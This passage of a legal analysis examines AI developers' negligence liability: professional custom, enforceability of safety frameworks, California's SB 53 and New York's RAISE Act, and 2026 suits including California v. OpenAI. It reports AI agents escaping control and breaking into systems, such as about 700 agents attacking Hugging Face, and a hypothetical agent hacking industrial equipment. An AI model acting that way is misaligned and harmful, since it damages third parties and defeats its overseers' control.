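English law took a similar approach in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). In 1954 doctors had given John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy for depression, without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Medical opinion differed on both precautions. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found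 for the hospital.

Taken literally, this rule would let a doctor win by producing a few respectable witnesses. The House of Lords qualified it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old, suffered brain damage when his breathing failed in hospital. The doctor on call had not come to see him. She said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a body of expert opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis, which normally means that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject the views of competent experts on this ground only rarely. He did not do so here, because the tube carried risks of its own, and the claim failed.

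English courts have largely stopped letting professional practice decide what doctors must tell patients about a treatment's risks. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to disclose material risks, with narrow exceptions, even if other doctors would have kept quiet.

### The noise code in Baker v Quantum Clothing

The strongest English precedent from outside the professions is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* (2011), which concerned the noise of knitting machines. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire factory in 1971, at 15. Over the next 18 years, noise averaging about 85 decibels over a working day slightly damaged her hearing. The trial judge, Inglis, valued the injury at £5,000 but dismissed her claim because her employer had kept within the limit in a government code of practice.

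The Department of Employment published that code in 1972. The code recommended that nobody should spend eight hours a day in steady noise above 90 decibels, and that employers who could not reduce the noise should provide ear protectors. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so 90 decibels carries about three times the sound energy of 85. But people's ears vary, and the code also cautioned that its limits were "not in themselves guaranteed to remove all risk".

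By 1976 an employer could look up roughly how large the remaining risk was. Pretty Polly, another of the companies in the case, drew up a table in 1982 that put the risk of hearing damage after 40 years of exposure at 21% for 90 decibels, 10% for 85 and zero for 80. Inglis also found that no reasonable employer could have used cost as an excuse for not offering protection below 90 decibels. Under Learned Hand's test, the employers might have been found negligent.

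English judges start from a different test, which Swanwick set out in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). An employer may follow a recognised practice that has worked without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be "clearly bad". The employer must keep reasonably up to date with new knowledge, and one who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a deafness case, Mustill added that courts should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow".

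The Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Lord Mance gave great weight to the advice employers had received. Noise engineers told their clients to work to 90 decibels, and factory inspectors concentrated on enforcing the same figure. Employers' position changed once the trade had learned from a British consultation paper of a 1986 European directive that would require them to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels. The majority allowed two years to introduce the protectors and held that average employers became liable only on 1 January 1990, the day new regulations took effect. Mrs Baker so lost the two-thirds of £5,000 that the Court of Appeal had awarded her.

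The majority applied the same reasoning to the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. A code with no legal force of its own therefore helped determine the meaning of a statute that carried criminal penalties.

According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke would have held employers liable from the late 1970s. Kerr objected that the companies wanted to rely on the code's limit while ignoring its warning. Anyone who had read the code knew that noise below 90 decibels might damage some workers' hearing, and from 1976 could estimate how many. The minister responsible had called the code "a blueprint for action", and Kerr said it was certainly not one for inaction. He was especially critical of an engineer who agreed that his advice dealt with how to comply with the code, not how to avoid foreseeable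 harm. Kerr was probably more accurate about what the published evidence showed. The majority's case is stronger on fairness, since a small factory owner with a clear official limit had little reason to commission a statistical study.

But following the code did not protect every employer from liability. By early 1983, Pretty Polly and the large textile group Courtaulds understood that noise between 85 and 90 decibels could damage some workers' hearing. That year, Courtaulds' lawyers and medical officer recommended protectors at those levels, while the company was opposing, on economic grounds, a European proposal to require them. The Supreme Court restored Inglis's ruling that both companies had to provide protection from the start of 1985, five years before average employers had to. The average employers included a small firm where apparently nobody had heard of the code. Inglis had admitted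 that it was "not attractive" to treat firms with safety departments more harshly than those that "wallow in relative ignorance".

Lord Mance would have excused Courtaulds and Pretty Polly too, because he thought they had merely formed a stricter opinion than their competitors from the same published material. Lord Dyson answered that a company cannot keep relying on a limit it has concluded is no longer acceptable. Mance's view did not win a majority.

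### Would a court defer to AI developers?

Lord Dyson said that no rule of law makes an official code the standard of care. He said that following one will often be a defence, but not if interested parties lobbied hard to weaken it or if it has fallen behind the science. His remarks and the medical cases suggest that courts defer to a practice when it rests on settled knowledge, when its authors are independent of the defendant's commercial interest and have official or professional standing, and when the defendant has no reason to think it out of date. No judge has set these conditions out as a checklist. Medicine meets some of them imperfectly, and frontier AI developers would struggle to meet any of them.

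The knowledge behind the noise code was unusually solid. A physiologist and a physicist had related measured exposure to expected hearing loss, and nobody learned much more about the danger in the next 15 years. Medical science is less certain, and Choi argues that courts defer to doctors precisely because of that uncertainty. But doctors who disagree about a treatment can compare what happened to earlier patients, while AI developers have no such record for the most serious risks. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that the US government acknowledges a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" in its own AI Risk Management Framework. A factory inspector could use a sound meter to check whether noise exceeded the 90-decibel limit, but no instrument measures the chance that an AI agent will break into somebody's computer.

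Independence is another problem. Employers and workers were both represented on the committee that recommended the noise code, whereas AI companies write their own safety frameworks. Doctors have commercial interests too, but they owe their patients a duty of loyalty and can lose their licences. A joint standards body set up by AI companies could do better than their individual policies if outsiders controlled the drafting. If the companies controlled it, a claimant would cite Lord Dyson's remarks on lobbying against the resulting standard.

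Official authorship is the easiest condition for governments to meet. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from a public agency, but it leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment", so a developer would struggle to prove that it complied. An official code with specific tests and limits would carry far more weight in an English court.

A voluntary AI standard would also go out of date quickly. The 90-decibel limit lasted well over a decade because human hearing did not change, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Developers would also find it hard to argue that they knew no more than the average employer, since each has private test results for its unreleased models. Even Lord Mance accepted that a company must do more if its extra diligence gives it new knowledge, as these tests do.

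Suppose an official code in the ammonia example had required tests before release but made later limits on an agent's access optional. An average developer could probably have relied on the code, but this developer's engineers had proposed the $200,000 block. Lord Mance might have called their proposal a stricter opinion about a familiar risk, while Lord Dyson would have been more likely to hold it against the company. If the engineers had watched the agent break into industrial equipment during a test, neither judge would have been likely to excuse the company, which unfortunately gives a developer a reason not to run the test.

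### Are AI developers a profession?

Choi thinks courts should treat an occupation as a profession when its members must rely on judgment because the science is inexact, when even competent work sometimes ends badly, and when society cannot do without the service. He does not think licences, degrees or codes of ethics are necessary, and points out that medical education and ethics were unsettled when the malpractice doctrine began.

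Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, argued that software developers qualify as professionals whose own practice should set the standard of care. A program can fail at any point in its code, nobody can test every path through it, and experts have never agreed on which methods are safest. A jury would therefore have little basis for defining reasonable programming.

Choi is less sure about the people who build AI models. They choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the training data, but the algorithm builds the model automatically. They can also test the model on data it has not seen, which gives a court more objective evidence than ordinary software testing does. He therefore thinks experts may agree on standards for much of this work, in which case ordinary reasonable care would be enough. He favoured strict liability until AI became essential, as American lawyers did for aviation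 in the 1930s.

Choi doubted in 2024 that society depended on AI, which is harder to maintain now. His point about testing also applies better to an image classifier than to an agent that can take thousands of different actions, though he acknowledged that generative systems are harder to test. Later that year he was more favorable to custom, writing that it is "arguably" a better standard for AI because practices are changing too fast, and differ too much, for a single idea of reasonable care. Under that standard, experts would at least have to explain in court what the industry does, and juries could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

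Other scholars put more weight on the institutions around a profession. Hurwitz and Lu observe that courts mostly apply the professional standard to members of self-regulating professions, and computer science is not one. The closest comparison may be the sales representatives who advise surgeons on using a medical device during operations. They have no medical licence but may know more about the device than the surgeon, and it is unclear which standard should apply to them. Sharma (2025) argues that changing the standard of care is unlikely to reform AI development unless self-governing institutions and cultural change accompany it. Choi doubts that self-government would work, since many of the field's most prominent members have warned that it will not.

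A more basic objection is that disagreement over methods may leave a court with no practice to defer to. Two rival schools of surgery each have many surgeons and many past patients. If five AI companies use five different safety methods, each method has only one company behind it, and that company could meet the customary standard by doing whatever it usually does. Pennsylvania's requirement of a "considerable number" of respected practitioners would rule that out, unless the company could show that engineers elsewhere also approved of its method.

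AI engineers might share professional standards on some points. They move between companies and publish some of their work, and they probably agree more about how to protect a model's weights from theft than about how to predict what an agent will do. A court could reasonably defer to them on protecting weights but not on predicting an agent's behavior, where it would find little beyond each company's own policy.

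## How a company's own safety promises become enforceable

A developer's own safety policy can add to its legal duties, though it seldom protects the developer from a claim. A customer, a shareholder, an injured third party or a state attorney general may be able to enforce a safety promise, depending on its wording and audience.

### Contract

A promise becomes a contract when it is definite, the company appears to intend a legal obligation, and the other side gives something in return. American courts will sometimes enforce a promise even when the other side gave nothing in return, if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. English courts mostly allow such reliance only as a defence.

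Public statements of policy usually fail these tests. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, although its website promised not to share them except to arrange travel. Passengers sued for breach of contract, but a federal judge dismissed the claim in *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004). He regarded the privacy statement as broad company policy, and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it. A safety framework on a developer's website has the same two weaknesses. The White House accord is weaker still, because Trump presented it as only morally binding.

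Contract works better when a customer or a government negotiates the promise. A bank that buys access to a model can write the developer's testing policy into the agreement. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. But the warehouse worker in the ammonia example would probably get nothing from such an agreement, because the parties did not make it for her benefit.

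### Voluntary undertakings

Tort law has a separate rule for people who start protecting others and then do it carelessly. In October 1951 the tug *Navajo* ran aground on Chandeleur Island, off Louisiana, and seawater ruined the cargo on its barge. The owners blamed the Coast Guard for letting the island's lighthouse go dark. The Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse there, but in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955) the Supreme Court held that once it did, and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working.

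The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives the usual American test for liability to third parties. A defendant who undertakes a service for somebody else, and should see that a third party's safety depends on it, must perform it with reasonable care. The third party can recover for physical harm if the defendant's carelessness increased the risk, if the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed her, or if she or the person receiving the service relied on it.

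Suppose the developer in the ammonia example had promised to monitor its agents for break-ins and then let the monitoring lapse. The worker had never heard of the promise, so she did not rely on it. Her best argument is that the customer relied on it. If the customer cancelled its own monitoring because of the promise, she was in more danger than if the developer had never made it. If the customer had never monitored anything, the lapse left her no worse off than she would have been without the promise, and many courts would not count that as an increased risk. Courts also disagree about whether a bare promise, with no action behind it, is an undertaking at all. She would still have her ordinary negligence claim, but the promise would add little to it except evidence.

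*In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* shows how narrow the undertaking rule is. Syngenta sold American farmers a genetically modified corn seed before China had approved it for import. China began rejecting American corn shipments in November 2013, corn prices fell, and farmers sued, including many who had never planted the seed. A general assurance that a company will market a product responsibly is hard to bring under the rule, which covers protective services and normally applies only to physical harm, whereas the farmers had lost money. They reached a jury on ordinary negligence instead, arguing that Syngenta had created a foreseeable risk by selling the seed too early. In 2017 that jury awarded Kansas farmers about $218 million, and Syngenta later settled the national litigation for about $1.5 billion. Businesses disrupted by an AI agent would face the same difficulty with an undertaking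 claim.

A promise to a particular person about a particular danger is a better candidate for enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a woman known as Jane Doe alleges that she reported a ChatGPT user to OpenAI, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but neither followed up nor restricted the account. Her claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. To also win on an undertaking theory, she would have to show that OpenAI's reply led her to forgo some other protection, such as going to the police sooner, or otherwise increased the danger.

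### Deceptive practices

A safety promise can also become enforceable because the company advertises it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed.

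Whether a safety promise can be enforced depends heavily on its wording. An investigator can check a statement that an outside auditor tests every model before release, but "We are committed to safety" is too vague to be false. Companies get most of their protection from vague wording. They get some from making promises about the future, because a later change of mind does not by itself make such a promise deceptive.

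The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against further deception and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

State laws fill some of these gaps. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices, and the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of violations. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property,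 and they can get an injunction and their money back, but not compensation for an injury. The warehouse worker bought nothing from the developer, so she has no money to get back.

Florida is already using its consumer statute this way. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's attorney general announced a suit alleging that OpenAI hid serious risks and suppressed internal warnings while it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The 1 June 2026 complaint has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

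### Statements to investors

Shareholders can bring their own claim when a company misleads them about safety. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. After an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 men in April 2010, shareholders argued that the company had boasted of a safety record it did not have. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it settled for $265 million. That money went to shareholders, and the miners' families had to bring separate claims.

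The law is stricter for a company that offers shares to the public. If the registration document contains an important falsehood, buyers can recover from the company without proving that the company knew it was false. Companies' lawyers therefore insist on frank warnings, which others can then quote. In its amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Two days later, that warning appeared in a lawsuit seeking to stop Anthropic from developing more advanced models.

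### Internal rules as evidence of negligence

Even if nobody can enforce a company's rule directly, a claimant may be able to show it to a jury. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle in a store's garden area, and her lawyers showed the jury the store's employee handbook. The trial judge told jurors that the handbook tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, accepting the usual objection that a careful company's rules may demand more than the ordinary care the law requires. It also reasoned that the law should not discourage companies from setting higher standards.

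The handbook could still be admitted as evidence, but it could not define the standard of care. It could still help a claimant considerably, because a written rule suggests that the company knew about the danger and considered the precaution practical. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which blames a man's mental crisis partly on the GPT-4o model, alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week. If OpenAI's own specialists thought months of testing were necessary, the jury can use their judgment as a benchmark, even without proof that the company had promised anyone that much testing.

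Internal records can also weaken a company's defence against punitive damages. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc points to cases in which manufacturers followed industry standards but knew about a remaining danger, or resisted a safer design to save money. He also writes that courts already use frameworks like the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define the standard of care. His evidence is thin, because the decisions he quotes involve a school district and a cruise line, not AI.

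### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A legislature can avoid many of these difficulties by requiring companies to keep their own safety promises. California did so in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act's text.

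The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it sets risk thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages models it uses only internally.

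The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which can make those standards legally binding indirectly. No statute requires AI developers in California to follow ISO/IEC 42001, but a large developer that commits to it in its framework must then follow it.

When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on it, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

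New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that New York gives developers less time to report incidents and gives its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, more power to make rules, but omits California's whistleblower protections.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
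|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty to follow own framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
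| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

Both legislatures softened their bills before settling on these terms. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and an earlier version of its bill would have required audits from 2030. New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

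The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or a model's escape from control. A developer could therefore comply with both Acts without considering smaller accidents, such as one that injures a warehouse worker.

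Neither Act takes away a victim's other claims, at least in California, where SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under existing law. SB 53 may even help some victims. A developer that breaks its framework now breaks a statute, so someone hurt in a catastrophe could invoke negligence per se, which in California raises a presumption of negligence. The developer would answer that SB 53 is mainly about transparency. The enforcement clause may also leave room for private suits, because it reserves civil penalties to the attorney general but does not mention injunctions. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let private plaintiffs base an unfair competition claim on a statute that gave them no right to sue, but whether they could do so with SB 53 is unsettled.

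### Weak frameworks and amended ones

The duty to follow a framework is only as demanding as the framework. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. If a developer writes that it will "consider" outside testing when "appropriate", it can comply by considering it. The attorney general could penalise a developer whose framework left out one of the ten required matters, but would have much more trouble penalising one whose framework covered all ten vaguely.

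A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how ambiguous wording can give a company a defence when it is accused of breaking its own safety promises. Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate alone for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

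OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the company settled the meaning of its own rule when the rule became inconvenient, and it admitted that it had no definitive test for the kind of autonomy its reading depended on. A court might hold a company to the ordinary meaning of its words, as courts often do with the author of an unclear contract, but only if the attorney general brings a case. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company chooses its own plan, changes it when necessary and does not lie about it.

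A company can also amend a rule instead of breaking it. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that gives substantial help to a novice attacker, and tests show that a new model does. Releasing the model under that rule could bring a penalty. If the developer raises its threshold first, SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the Act does not clearly require publication before the new threshold takes effect, so the developer might release the model before explaining the change.

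Having to explain a weaker rule in public restrains a company somewhat, and employees who report violations have legal protection. A negligence claimant could also show a jury both versions of the framework and their dates. But outsiders will often struggle to find out whether a company followed either version. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's financial regulator could perhaps use its rule-making power to require more definite frameworks.

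### The lawsuits of 2026

The most important test so far is *California v. OpenAI*, which Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Bonta is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares.

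OpenAI's voluntary assurances are central to the deception claim. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. The public assurances mostly describe what OpenAI was doing at the time, so they are easier to prove false than a promise to be careful. The comparison that could hurt OpenAI most is between the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators and the 27 it had publicly disclosed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

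The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, but courts disagree about how far nuisance extends beyond its traditional subjects, such as pollution and blocked roads. California's courts have allowed nuisance claims against companies that promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, restitution, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which would let him base claims on violations of other statutes. This older law also has the advantage of not requiring him to show a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major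 laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at an early stage, and the state has not yet proved its allegations.

OpenAI also faces the class action over the same intrusion. The plaintiffs rely on the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which lets the owner of a computer or its data sue someone who knowingly gains access without permission. Another statute, AB 316, addresses the argument that the agents acted on their own. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

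AB 316 does not decide the case, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. It also does not establish the knowledge that the computer access statute requires. OpenAI can still argue that nobody at the company knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, and it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The plaintiffs could use OpenAI's earlier warnings about AI cyberattacks as evidence of what it knew, although voluntary commitments play no formal part in this claim. This suit is also pending.

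Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November. They too invoke the Unfair Competition Law, but seek an injunction against further development of the most advanced models, not money. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they rely less on broken promises than on the companies' own warnings. These range from Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world to Anthropic's filing two days before the suit. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm they predict. The obvious reply is for the companies to cite their safety frameworks, which would give the court reason to examine whether those frameworks work.

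The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* may help them, because in that 2023 case the California Supreme Court counted staff time that an organisation had diverted to fight a threat to its mission. Persuading a judge to halt an industry's research will be much harder. The suit is not close to trial, and it seems the least likely of the group to win the remedy it seeks.

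The FTC is still investigating and has accused nobody. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so the companies' published promises are likely to matter much as they do in California.

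### Whether enforcement teaches companies to promise less

Negligence law already gives companies a reason to keep their rules vague, and that reason grows stronger as more people can enforce a promise. The discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this worry to ordinary speech, because a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives developers a reason not to talk about it at all. Their silence would be a loss, since outsiders learn much of what they know about these risks from the companies.

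American courts generally do not let a claimant use safety measures that a company adopted after an accident to prove that it was negligent beforehand, because companies might otherwise leave the danger in place. The Indiana court's treatment of Wal-Mart's handbook follows similar reasoning. SB 53's good-faith exception also attempts a compromise, and it should protect an engineer who explains a risk honestly but turns out to be wrong.

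Companies also have commercial reasons to make safety promises. Business customers want assurances before they give an AI agent access to their systems, and investors want to know about risks. Both would value a promise less if nobody could enforce it. A developer that promises nothing still has a duty to take reasonable care, so a jury may view a developer with no testing policy less favorably than one that fell slightly short of a good policy.

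The objection is weaker against a statute that makes companies publish a framework, as large developers must in California, because they cannot avoid enforcement by having none. Small penalties also limit the chilling effect as well as the deterrent. If a company thinks it has a one in five chance of breaking a commitment, and would face a single $1 million penalty, the commitment costs it at most $200,000 in expected penalties. The advice to be vague makes more sense where companies risk lawsuits for injuries or large-scale deception, which are a greater worry.

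The objection is strongest when it concerns vagueness. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a developer a legal reason to choose a strict numerical threshold over a loose description, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that loose descriptions are useful to developers. Enforcement against false statements of fact still seems worthwhile, because a company can avoid liability by telling the truth. For promises about future precautions, a legislature would have to set a minimum that companies cannot avoid through careful wording, or reward them for promising more.

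## Laws that reward compliance with a defence, immunity or federal override

A developer would probably value protection from lawsuits more than any other reward for making stricter promises, but the industry cannot grant itself that protection. A rule that companies write together does not remove the legal claims of people who never agreed to it. A legislature can remove those claims, or make them depend on whether the defendant followed a private body's standard.

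The table lists the devices from weakest to strongest, with ordinary evidence first for comparison.

| Device | Effect on the claim | How the claimant can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The jury weighs the defendant's compliance with everything else | Persuade the jury that a careful company would have done more |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that the defendant is not liable | Prove a ground for rebuttal that the statute allows |
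| Affirmative defence | The claim fails if the defendant proves that it met the conditions | Show that the defendant did not meet them |
| Immunity | The court dismisses the claim, often at an early stage | Fit the case into an exception, such as fraud |
| Preemption | Federal law cancels the state claim | Show that the claim falls outside what federal law overrides |

These labels are only a rough guide, because a narrow immunity can protect a company less than a presumption that is nearly impossible to rebut.

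### A presumption that failed and an immunity that held

Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the product met the mandatory federal safety standards that covered the risk. A claimant can rebut this presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information the government needed.

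In September 2016, a car hit Benjamin and Kristi Reavis's 2002 Lexus from behind in Dallas. Their front seats collapsed backwards onto their two small children, who suffered serious head injuries. The seats met the federal strength standard, which regulators had adopted in the 1960s from an engineering society's recommended practice. A jury awarded the family about $242 million in 2018. In *Toyota Motor Sales v. Reavis* (2021), a Texas appeals court held that the family had produced enough evidence to rebut the presumption in Toyota's favour. The presumption gave Toyota very little protection, because the family could attack the old standard with much the same expert evidence it already needed to prove a defective design.

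Michigan was far more generous to drug companies. Under a 1995 statute, a drug was not legally defective, and its maker was not liable, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and its label. Companies that had bribed officials or misled the agency were not protected. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), people who blamed diet drugs for their injuries argued that the legislature had unlawfully handed its power to the FDA, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the statute. Their argument might have been harder to answer if the approving body had been private. A federal appeals court then made the fraud exception almost useless in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), holding that claimants could not prove the fraud themselves and needed a finding by the federal government. Michigan repealed the protection, effective February 2024.

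Both states rewarded compliance with government requirements, whereas a 2018 Ohio law rewards compliance with voluntary standards. It gives a business an affirmative defence to tort claims that its poor security caused a data breach, if the business follows a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Eligible frameworks include one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the ISO 27000 family of standards. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to conform to the new version. The Ohio law is probably the closest existing model for an AI safe harbour.

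### What the states have offered AI companies

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. Fryc describes the Act more broadly, as giving an affirmative defence to companies that comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised framework, which would make it similar to Ohio's law.

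The defence also applies only to cases under the Act itself. Only the state attorney general can bring those cases, and they concern a short list of mostly intentional wrongs, such as designing a system to encourage suicide. The warehouse worker in the ammonia example could not sue under the Act, so the developer could not use the defence against her. In her negligence claim, the developer's compliance with NIST's framework would still be only evidence.

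Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was the first American law to require businesses using such systems to align their risk management with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that met the Act's requirements had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A company that found and fixed a violation could also plead an affirmative defence if it otherwise complied with a recognised framework. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and a state working group then removed the references to outside standards from its proposed rewrite of the Act, as Fryc reports.

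Several 2026 bills would go further than either state and protect companies from product liability suits by injured people. Fryc lists Illinois's SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland's HB 712 and Vermont's H 792. To qualify, a developer would have to test, validate and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices". It would also have to send the attorney general a data sheet on the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and results from red-teaming (tests in which people try to make the system misbehave). A business that merely uses the system would need only a risk management framework that takes account of outside standards.

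The phrase "industry best practices" would come close to reversing *The T.J. Hooper*, because the industry would set the standard by which it is judged. New York's S 1169 is more careful because it would require companies to follow NIST's framework or another standard that the attorney general has designated. Most of the other bills leave open who decides which standards qualify.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) offered developers the broadest protection from claims over catastrophes. Under the bill, a frontier developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also satisfy the publication condition by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. According to BillTrack50, the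 protection would end if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

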